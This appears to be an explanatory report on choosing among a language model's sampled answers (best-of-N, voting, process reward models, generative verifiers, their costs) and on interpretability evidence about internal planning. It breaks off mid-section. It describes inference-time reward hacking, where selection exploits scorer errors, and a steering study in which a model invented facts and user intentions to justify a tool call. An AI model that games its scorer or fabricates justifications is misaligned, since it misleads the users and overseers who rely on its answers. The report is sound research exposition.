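# Choosing among a language model's answers with reward models and verifiers: deliberation added from outside

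## How a language model produces an answer, and what selection adds

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot writes its reply by making many such predictions in a row. Developers often have the model write several answers to the same question, rate each answer with a separate test or model, and show the user only the one selected. In the simplest version, best-of-N, a program draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. Other versions count votes or check partial answers along the way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models, reports that techniques related to best-of-N often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which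 use extra computation on a query.

Selection of this kind does not change the network's weights. It adds a comparison between answers and a standard for comparing them, and people outside the model choose both.

### One token at a time

The network's share of the work is the forward pass: a single run of the context through its layers, ending in a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Then a sampler, which is a short piece of ordinary code outside the network, picks one token. The software appends that token to the context and runs the network again on the longer text, and so on until a stop token comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

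$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

The sampler's best-known setting is the temperature, $\tau$. It divides every logit before the softmax, so that token $i$ with logit $s_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

At temperature $\tau = 1$, the sampler draws from the model's own distribution. As $\tau$ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even. In their survey of generation methods, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) note that companies selling access to models often run the sampler themselves. Customers can set the temperature but increasingly cannot see the model's distribution.

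A toy example shows how little information the sampler uses. The prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", and only three tokens can begin the answer: "4", "3" and "Let" (as in "Let's work it out"). Their logits are 2, 1 and 0.

| Opening token | Logit | Probability at τ = 0.5 | at τ = 1 | at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| "3" | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| "Let" | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

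Greedy decoding always starts the answer with "4". Sampling at $\tau = 1$ picks the first token at random, choosing "4" about two times in three and "Let" about one time in eleven.

Suppose that answers opening with "Let" do the multiplication step by step and are right 95% of the time, that answers opening with "4" are quick guesses and right 60% of the time, and that answers opening with "3" are always wrong (the product is 408). Anyone comparing the finished answers would choose the one that starts with "Let". Neither rule makes this comparison, because the finished answers do not exist yet when the sampler picks the opening token. With these invented numbers, a single draw at $\tau = 1$ gives a right answer 48% of the time. If we draw four answers independently and use a calculator to pick out a correct one when there is one, the chance of a right answer rises to 93%, with the same network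 and logits.

The network's probabilities may already reflect where each opening tends to lead. Whether models plan ahead in this way is an empirical question that interpretability researchers have studied. Either way, no step in the generation loop compares finished answers.

Beam search, an old decoding method, keeps several partial answers, extends each of them, and retains the most probable. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) points out that it ranks them by token likelihood, with little capacity to stop and evaluate progress towards a goal. Likelihood is also a poor standard. A survey by Welleck and colleagues reports that when researchers searched translation models for the single most probable output, they often got an empty string. The survey compares this to a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads,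 but the coin usually produces a mix of heads and tails. A useful selection step therefore needs both several options and a standard that comes from somewhere other than the model's own probabilities.

### What counts as deliberation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a kind of reasoning in which someone considers a set of alternatives not yet carried out and asks which is best, or at least sufficiently supported by reasons. In *Weighing Reasons*, the philosopher Cullity describes deliberation as trying to work out how strong the reasons for and against each option are, and to reach a conclusion from that.

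In this report, deliberation means comparing two or more options against a standard before committing to one. It requires no reasons and no first-person point of view, so a script that runs two programs through a test suite and returns the one that passes counts as deliberating. Read literally, the definition also covers greedy decoding, which compares tokens by probability. The interesting cases compare whole answers or meaningful steps, using a standard other than the probability of the text.

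A comparison like that could happen inside the forward pass, if the layers represent several continuations and favour one before any token appears. Nobody could tell from the output alone. It could also happen in the long working that many current models write before they answer, which may set out two approaches and drop one. The same token loop produces that text, but each new token can depend on the alternatives already written. Or it could happen outside the model, where a program collects several answers, has something rate them, and returns one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call sampling many outputs parallel scaling and writing one much longer output serial scaling. This report is about the procedure outside the model. The forward pass and written reasoning matter here mainly because they affect whether the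 model already does what that procedure is meant to add.

Researchers have used the word "deliberate" for outside procedures for some years. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) described language models as "confined to token-level, left-to-right decision-making" and proposed a search over partial solutions as the remedy. The contrast between the model's own decision-making and the outside search was clearer in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length in writing. Even then it was not complete, because the search ran outside the network but relied on the language model itself to evaluate the partial solutions.

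A LessWrong post, *An explanation for every token using an LLM to sample*, replaces the usual sampler with GPT-4, which picks each token and explains its choice. The author expects GPT-4 to be less swayed by a spurious pattern in the prompt, such as a run of questions whose answer was always (A), but notes that discounting the pattern would make answers worse if it were a genuine hint.

### Scorers, and what they stand in for

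The generator is the language model that writes the answers, and a candidate is one complete or partial answer sampled from it. A scorer is anything that rates or judges candidates. It may be a reward model, which gives each candidate a number, a verifier, which accepts or rejects each candidate, or a vote among the candidates. Examples of verifiers are unit tests for a program, a proof checker, and a second language model acting as judge.

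The scorer outputs a proxy score, which stands in for the true quality its designers wanted to measure. In Welleck and colleagues' account, a reward function approximates users' notion of an acceptable answer, which nobody knows how to measure, and a learned scorer approximates the reward function. Even unit tests yield a proxy, since a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input.

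To train a reward model, developers collect prompts with two responses each and have people, or another model, mark the better one. They take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952, ties these numbers to the choices:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

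Training adjusts the weights to reduce $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$, averaged over the pairs, where $y^+$ is the response the judge preferred. If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the formula gives the judge's choice a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31, so training adjusts the weights more for that pair. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model made by training a 72-billion-parameter language model on human preference pairs. Its developers found that one pass through the data worked better than longer training.

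The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen, on its calibration and on its downstream effects, instead of treating its raw score as a measure of quality.

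The deeper problem is that the comparisons are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits such labels well will reward confidence too. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number can capture them, and that it doesn't matter who is judging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and says they often fail in practice.

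In an everyday example from Cullity, someone has a stronger reason to eat at Angela's than at Bernie's, but no stronger reason to go to a Chopin concert than to eat at Bernie's, and no stronger reason to eat at Angela's than to go to the concert. No three numbers can represent all of these comparisons, but a reward model would still give each option a number.

True quality can also be hard to define. For a sum, it is whether the answer is right. For a conversation or a short story, Sriraman and Block doubt that a true numerical reward exists, because people only ever supply comparisons. They instead use the win-rate, which is how often a judge with the true preferences would pick the returned response over one from a reference model. Researchers who use different definitions can reach different conclusions about the same selection rule, so it helps to know which definition a result relies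 on.

### What the evidence has to settle

An overseer is anyone answerable for a system's output, such as a developer or an auditor. When candidate answers are compared outside the generator, the overseer can inspect the scoring rule, keep the rejected candidates, and change the standard without retraining the generator. The advantage over a comparison inside the network's layers may be smaller than it seems, because the overseer still doesn't know why the generator wrote those candidates, and if the scorer is itself a neural network, the reasons for its ratings are obscure too.

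Selection can also go wrong when the scorer is flawed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the candidate with the top proxy score is likely to be one that the scorer overrates, and drawing more candidates gives the scorer more chances to make a large mistake. The paper uses the term "inference-time reward hacking" for cases where, past some threshold, harder selection keeps raising the proxy score while true quality falls. Lambert's examples of what models learn to exploit during training include long, confident-sounding responses and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Selection can run into the same weaknesses without any training of the generator.

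The evidence on these questions varies in kind and strength. Interpretability researchers can test most directly whether a model weighs options before it writes, by examining and altering its internal activity, but their results are for particular models and prompts. Proofs give exact statements about idealised selection. Sriraman and Block's results, for instance, depend on how often the scorer and the true preferences disagree about pairs of typical responses, which leaves open how a real reward model would fare. Benchmarks measure how often the selected answer is correct, mostly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Controlled experiments can track both the proxy score and true quality as the number of candidates grows, but the experimenter must choose a stand-in for true quality, often another reward model. Systems in use should provide the strongest evidence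 but are the least documented. Lambert's remark about "Pro" tiers, for example, includes no product names or figures.

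## Selection procedures, step by step

Suppose a generator has tried the same arithmetic problem five times, and a reward model has estimated how likely each solution is to be correct. In order of arrival, the candidates are:

| Candidate | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.2 |

Nobody has graded the answers, so a selection program must choose one using only this table. Sensible procedures select different answers.

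### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N is the shortest procedure. From the candidates $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ for the prompt $x$, the program returns the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \; r(x, y_i).$$

Here that is candidate 4, so the answer is 15. The other scores don't affect the result as long as they stay below 0.9, and neither does the fact that three candidates agree on 12.

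Accept-or-reject resampling does not require ranking. The program draws candidates one at a time and returns the first one a verifier accepts, stopping if the budget runs out. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish this from ranking because a verifier judges each candidate independently. A reward model can also serve as the verifier if someone sets a threshold. If a candidate needs a score of at least 0.5, candidate 3 (answer 12) and candidate 4 (answer 15) both pass, and the program returns 12 because it drew candidate 3 first. If the score must exceed 0.5, only candidate 4 passes, so the program returns 15.

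When several candidates pass, a selection procedure needs a second rule to choose among them. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) run candidate programs on the available tests and return the passing one with the highest average log-probability per token. If none passes, they return the most probable candidate.

Self-consistency does without a scoring model. The program samples $m$ worked solutions, extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each, and returns the most common one:

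$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example 12 wins by three votes to two.

Score-weighted voting replaces each vote with the candidate's score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} r(x, y_i).$$

The scores for 12 add up to 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2 and the scores for 15 add up to 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so 12 wins again, narrowly. Averaging the scores instead would give 0.4 for 12 and 0.55 for 15, so 15 would win.

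The weighted vote asks more of the scores than best-of-N does. Subtract 0.2 from all five, and best-of-N still returns candidate 4. But the totals become 0.6 and 0.7, and the weighted vote switches to 15. Since Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, it makes little sense to add up the raw output of a reward model trained that way. Weighted voting suits scores that estimate a probability of correctness, where zero means something. (There are also soft rules, which favour high scores without always taking the top one, and pessimistic rules, which distrust unusual candidates. Both matter mainly as defences against reward hacking.)

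### What trained scorers and votes added

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied best-of-N to GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Their scorer, which they called a verifier, output the probability that a solution was correct. They briefly fine-tuned a GPT-3 model as the generator, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest score.

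A 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a scorer of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering once. Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain with that from a roughly thirtyfold increase in model size.

They pointed out a weakness in their labels, which count a solution as correct even when bad reasoning reaches the right final number by luck. They found that a large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer. They suspected that the scorer often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the work thoroughly. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates sampled per problem up to about 400, then began to fall, an early sign of overoptimization.

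One of their variations combines ranking with voting by taking a majority vote among only the top-scoring candidates' answers. With 100 samples, it worked best to count the top three to five candidates, and with 3,200 samples, about the top 30. In the five-candidate example, the top three are candidates 4, 3 and 1, and 12 wins by two votes to one.

Five months later, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) dropped the trained scorer in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. On GSM8K, greedy decoding from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.5% of the problems. Choosing the most common answer among 40 sampled solutions solved 74.4%. In one of their examples, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops were. The greedy solution subtracts only the 20 miles and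 answers 40, while two sampled solutions reach the correct answer, 25, in different ways.

They hypothesized that correct solutions tend to agree on the final answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect solutions reach different answers. If so, the right answer can get the most votes without a majority. In the earlier multiplication example, a single draw was right 48% of the time. If the wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, a large vote would almost always return the correct answer, 408.

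Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the generator assigned to the solution's text. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, accuracy was 74.1%, almost the same as with the plain vote, because the generator assigned nearly equal probabilities to all its solutions. Without the adjustment, accuracy was only 59.9%. The probabilities were little help in telling good solutions from bad ones.

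The method works only for final answers that a program can match, though, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Five essays would normally all differ, so each would get one vote. Where the method applies, it takes little compute. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which usually bring most of the gain.

### Does a vote weigh anything?

Best-of-N selects answers by whatever standard the reward model has learned, and resampling selects them by the verifier's test. Voting selects only by agreement among the samples. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the final answer the generator is most likely to reach, so the standard comes from the generator's distribution.

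Voting is partly a counterexample to the earlier point that a useful standard has to come from outside the model's probabilities. It can work because it adds up all the solutions that lead to the same answer. The correct answer can therefore be the most likely one even when any single correct solution is improbable as a piece of text.

Counting answers qualifies as deliberation on the thin definition, but it is hard to call it weighing in Cullity's sense, because the reasons behind each answer don't affect the count. A solution with an obvious mistake counts as much as a flawless one. A vote is better understood as measuring what the generator tends to answer. This can be useful, since Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winner correlated strongly with accuracy. A split vote is therefore a reason for caution.

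A majority vote can reject a correct answer that the model rarely produces. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 200 solutions to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The correct answer, 601, appeared only once, while the wrong answer 1 appeared 124 times. When the same model checked the solutions, the correct one scored 0.98 and those answering 1 scored at most 0.36, so choosing the highest-scoring solution gave the right answer. A vote weighted by these scores would almost certainly have failed too, because even an average score of 0.01 across the 124 wrong solutions would total 1.24, more than the correct solution's 0.98.

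Resampling, by contrast, has a standard, but if the first candidate passes, the program never checks a second, so strictly speaking it hasn't deliberated between answers.

### Scoring the steps

All these procedures require complete solutions, but a process reward model makes it possible to intervene earlier. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained one on human judgements of individual steps and released 800,000 such labels. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for high-school students, supervising the steps worked significantly better than supervising only the final answer. Their model solved 78% of a representative subset of the problems.

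The labels did not transfer well to PaLM 2. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, found that even best-of-N easily exploited a reward model trained on them. They attributed this to differences between the GPT-4 solutions that people had labelled and their own generator's solutions. They therefore made labels automatically, having the generator continue the solution several times from each step and using the results to estimate how likely the step was to lead to a correct answer. Such a score depends on the generator, so a valid step can score badly if the generator usually makes mistakes afterwards.

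Their beam search uses the forecasts to decide which partial solutions to continue. With $N = 16$ beams and a width of $M = 4$, it runs as follows:

1. Sample 16 versions of the first step.
2. Score each partial solution with the process reward model.
3. Keep the $N/M = 4$ best and discard the rest.
4. Sample four next steps from each survivor, which makes 16 longer partial solutions, and go back to step 2.

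The loop ends when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds, and a score-weighted vote then chooses among the final answers. Ordinary beam search uses the same loop but ranks candidates by likelihood. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as the special case with a depth of one.

The five-candidate table can't illustrate this procedure, because pruning affects which candidates are generated. If candidate 4 had opened with a step that scored badly, it would have been pruned before it could receive its 0.9.

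Lookahead search takes later steps into account when pruning. From each candidate step, the generator writes up to $k$ further steps at temperature 0, and the reward model's score at the point it reaches is used to judge the candidate. Snell and colleagues count this as $N \times (k+1)$ samples. For the same number of samples, lookahead generally did worse than the simpler methods. Beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets but often did worse at large ones, where it exploited errors in the reward model.

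The best method also depended on the difficulty of the problem. Beam search helped on fairly hard questions but hurt performance on easy ones as the budget grew. By choosing the method according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues nearly matched or exceeded best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the samples, for instance 16 instead of 64. This overstates the savings, because they estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and did not count those samples in the comparison.

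Guided search is still in use. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, guided by a process reward model, was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets.

### Written critiques and head-to-head comparisons

Unlike a conventional reward model, a generative verifier writes out a critique before it scores a solution. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to check a solution line by line and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of the token "Yes", averaged over $K$ separately sampled critiques $c_1, \ldots, c_K$:

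$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_k).$$

They normally used $K = 32$. Averaging matters because a critique can contain mistakes of its own.

In one test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for the pair. A candidate solution uses $10 as the full price of the pair instead of $20, so it gets a discounted price of $8 instead of $16 and concludes that Tim saves $42. A conventional reward model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the price of the pair and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

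Some cases were less clear-cut. For a solution to a harder algebra problem that contained a simplification error, the conventional score was 0.827 and the generative score was 0.438, which is below 0.5 but not low enough to be a confident rejection. Overall, using a generative verifier with 9 billion parameters to select answers raised the share of GSM8K problems solved by Gemini 1.0 Pro from 73% to 93.4%.

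*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier with 4 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it judges the steps of a solution. Trained only on whether final answers were right, it scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding faulty steps, and outperformed a conventional process reward model with 72 billion parameters.

In a pairwise tournament, a judge model reads two candidates at a time and picks the better one. In the round-robin version, every candidate meets every other, and the one with the most wins goes to the user. If the judge followed the scores in the five-candidate table, candidate 4 would win all four of its matches, and the tournament would return the same answer as best-of-N with more work. The extra work is worthwhile only if comparing candidates reveals something that scoring them separately misses.

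Zhao and colleagues have a good account of why it might. Language models often overlook an error when they read one solution, but the places where two solutions part ways show where to look. Their procedure uses one model for everything:

1. Sample 200 candidates.
2. Have the model check each candidate 50 times. In each check it rewrites the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and returns a verdict. The score is the share of favourable verdicts.
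3. If one candidate is clearly ahead, return it. If the leaders are within 0.05 of each other and disagree on the answer, compare them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and return the one that wins the most pairings.

In the five-candidate example, candidate 4 leads by 0.4, so the program would return 15 without a tournament. On real benchmarks Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the following numbers of problems:

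| Benchmark (questions) | One answer | Vote among 200 | Checking 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and 15 questions is a very small sample. The model dates from September 2024 and is far behind current ones, so the differences between columns are more informative than the scores. On MATH, checking without the tournament solved 457 problems, fewer than the vote, so the entire advantage over the vote came from the head-to-head comparisons. On LiveBench Reasoning, the comparisons added only three problems to the 94 that checking alone solved.

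Zhao and colleagues also looked only at questions with at least one correct candidate. Accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew, even though the checker had more wrong solutions to reject. They attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to contain a correct solution that is also well written, and so easier to verify.

### What selection costs

The procedures differ more in compute than in complexity. In the table below, $a$ is the share of candidates that a verifier accepts, $T$ is the number of steps in a solution, and $K$ is the number of critiques per candidate.

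| Procedure | Solutions written | Scorer calls | What the user waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, weighted vote | $N$ | $N$ | the slowest candidate, then scoring |
| Accept-or-reject, one at a time | $1/a$ on average | $1/a$ on average | every failed attempt in turn |
| Self-consistency | $N$ | none | the slowest candidate |
| Beam search | about $N$ | about $N \times T$ | $T$ rounds of writing and scoring |
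| Round-robin tournament | $N$ | $N(N-1)/2$ | the slowest candidate, then the comparisons |
| Best-of-N with written critiques | $N$ | $N \times K$ | the slowest candidate, then the longest critique |

A full tournament among 200 candidates takes 19,900 comparisons, so Zhao and colleagues use it only for near-ties. Almost all of their cost comes from checking each candidate. With 200 candidates, 50 checks each and about 13,000 tokens per check, the model writes 130 million tokens per question, which cost about $650 at the prices of the time. A rough first round of ten checks to remove the weakest candidates brought this down to $200. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker brought it down to $12, but also reduced the number of MATH problems solved from 467 to 456, slightly below the plain vote.

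Writing many candidates can be surprisingly quick when they run in parallel. A graphics processor has to load the model's weights from memory for every token, and it can use the same load for several candidates. Galanti and colleagues approximate the time for one step with $B$ parallel candidates as

$$t(B) \approx \max\left(\frac{bP}{\beta}, \; \frac{2BP}{F}\right),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the bytes per parameter, $\beta$ the memory bandwidth and $F$ the arithmetic speed. While the first term is larger, extra candidates are nearly free. On an Nvidia H100 the formula puts the crossover at about 295 candidates. Real systems slow down sooner. In their measurements, a model with 7 billion parameters took 1.35 times as long for four attempts as for one, and 1.73 times as long for eight. A processor that is already busy with other users' requests has less room to spare.

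This is the basis of their main result, from October 2026. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight attempts solved 77.8% of MBPP+, a set of 378 programming tasks, while a 32-billion-parameter model with one attempt solved 77.9%. The small model took half the time and used less than a quarter of the memory. It scored 0.4 to 6.1 percentage points higher than the larger model on three other coding benchmarks.

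The comparison slightly favors the small model, because its eight attempts were run through visible tests before selection and the large model's single answer was not. Some of the gain therefore comes from the tests. When Galanti and colleagues removed the visible tests and had a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model write its own, eight attempts reached 76.8% on MBPP+. On BigCodeBench, a harder set, 50 attempts reached 53.5% with self-written tests and 67.9% with the supplied ones. The selection rule in these runs, CodeT, combines testing with voting by looking for groups of programs that behave alike on the generated tests.

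Hardware also matters. On an Apple M3 Max chip, a 3-billion-parameter model needed eight attempts to match a 14-billion-parameter model on MBPP+, which made it clearly slower than the larger model.

If checking takes most of the compute, the obvious way to reduce the total is to check less. Qu (2026) argues in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* that many reasoning systems use a large fraction of their verifier calls on redundant or unpromising intermediate steps. Qu proposes ruling out infeasible moves with fixed rules, then ranking the rest with little compute before calling the verifier.

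*GICA* (Amiri, V and colleagues) treats the choice of what to check next as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which slot machine to try. Each verifier call takes compute and gives noisy information about one reasoning path. The method shares what it learns between related steps and concentrates on finding the best few paths at a chosen level of confidence. On three mathematics benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of checking every step. Compared with competing bandit methods, rather than with checking every step, it used 4.6 times fewer verifier calls and ran 4.5 times faster.

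The other way to reduce computing is to use a scorer that needs less of it. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues compared generative verifiers with hybrid methods built on conventional scoring, which outputs a number without a critique. At equal computing budgets of up to about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, the hybrids did better on AIME 2025. A written critique may be a better judgement of a single candidate, but the same amount of computing can generate and score many more candidates without critiques.

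## Interpretability evidence on whether models weigh options internally

If a model deliberates without outside help, its layers must compare options against a standard before it outputs a token. Most experiments test the weaker claims that a model represents several possible answers at once or that it settles on one early. Either finding is easy to mistake for evidence of a comparison.

Researchers mainly use two tools, probes and steering. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute). Researchers usually report its accuracy as AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the output changes. Even if a probe can read information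 from the activations, the model may not use it, and even if a push in some direction changes the output, the model may not normally make its choice that way.

### Planning a word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set the strictest test of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a later version of *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025). They say that a model engages in latent planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a lead-up that suits the word (backward planning). A probe alone can't establish this. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

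Hanna and Ameisen's clearest example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", but the model must first write "a" or "an". They broke the activations into features, each meant to respond to one concept, and traced how the features affect one another. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it more likely. Neither change did much when the right article was "a", which the models favour anyway. Qwen-3 14B chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a".

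This is planning by their definition, but it involves little deliberation. The circuit they describe arrives at a word and then at the article that fits it, and nothing in it compares "accountant" with "bookkeeper".

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found a feature for "rabbit" that shaped a whole line so it could end in that word. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. The 14B model completed the rhyme about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and boosted those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

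However, the earlier words in the steered lines did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word from these lines and had the model complete them, still under steering, it reached the new rhyme no more often than when it completed the original lines. In most of the circuits they inspected, the model wrote the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound near the end. A few circuits had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". They concluded that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14B model.

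That model is small by current standards, and planning seems to increase with size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme at the line break and just after it. The probes did better at the line break, by 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and by 0.38 in the 27-billion one. Planning also differs between model families. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), Gemma 2 9B has a feature for words rhyming with "night" that is also active at the line break, and steering there can change the rhyme, whereas the corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at that point. The largest current models may well plan further ahead, but these experiments did not test them.

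### Reading the answer before the reasoning

If a model has settled on its answer before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning can't be where it weighs the options. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models of up to 9 billion parameters on questions with two possible answers. They read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

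| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe is nearly perfect on tasks where written reasoning doesn't help, and weakest on those where it helps most. On logical deduction, the other four models scored only 0.69 to 0.78, probably because the models work out much of the logic in the text itself.

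Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the opposite answer. In one case, the model changed its verdict on a sports statement and justified the new verdict by calling Lionel Messi a basketball player. A conference abstract of the work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that steering flipped over 50% of answers. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because a model that is merely guessing after being steered will also flip half its answers on a two-way question. Steering with random vectors of the same length flipped fewer answers, which is better evidence. Steering had little effect on the one reasoning model they tried.

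Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models. They used probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an outside tool, such as a weather service, on two benchmarks. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Their accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

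According to their abstract, steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest settings, with reasoning switched on, the range was 11% to 79%. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked the model to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two judge models agreed on 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those cases, the judges found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, values or user intentions to justify the call.

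The evidence that these models decide first and reason afterwards is inconclusive. A probe may be picking up features of the question from which the decision usually follows, such as whether any listed tool fits the request, so it could predict a decision the model hasn't yet made. Both teams also kept adding the steering vector while the model wrote, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the answer tokens directly. Stopping the steering before the reasoning began would be a better test. Even if a model did commit early, it could have done so by comparing two answers or by simply associating the question with one of them.

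### Deciding along the way

Other evidence suggests that some answers depend on which token the sampler happens to draw. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that swapping a single token for a probable alternative can significantly change how a text turns out. It takes one solution, tries the likely alternatives at every token, samples many continuations from each alternative, and records the distribution of final answers.

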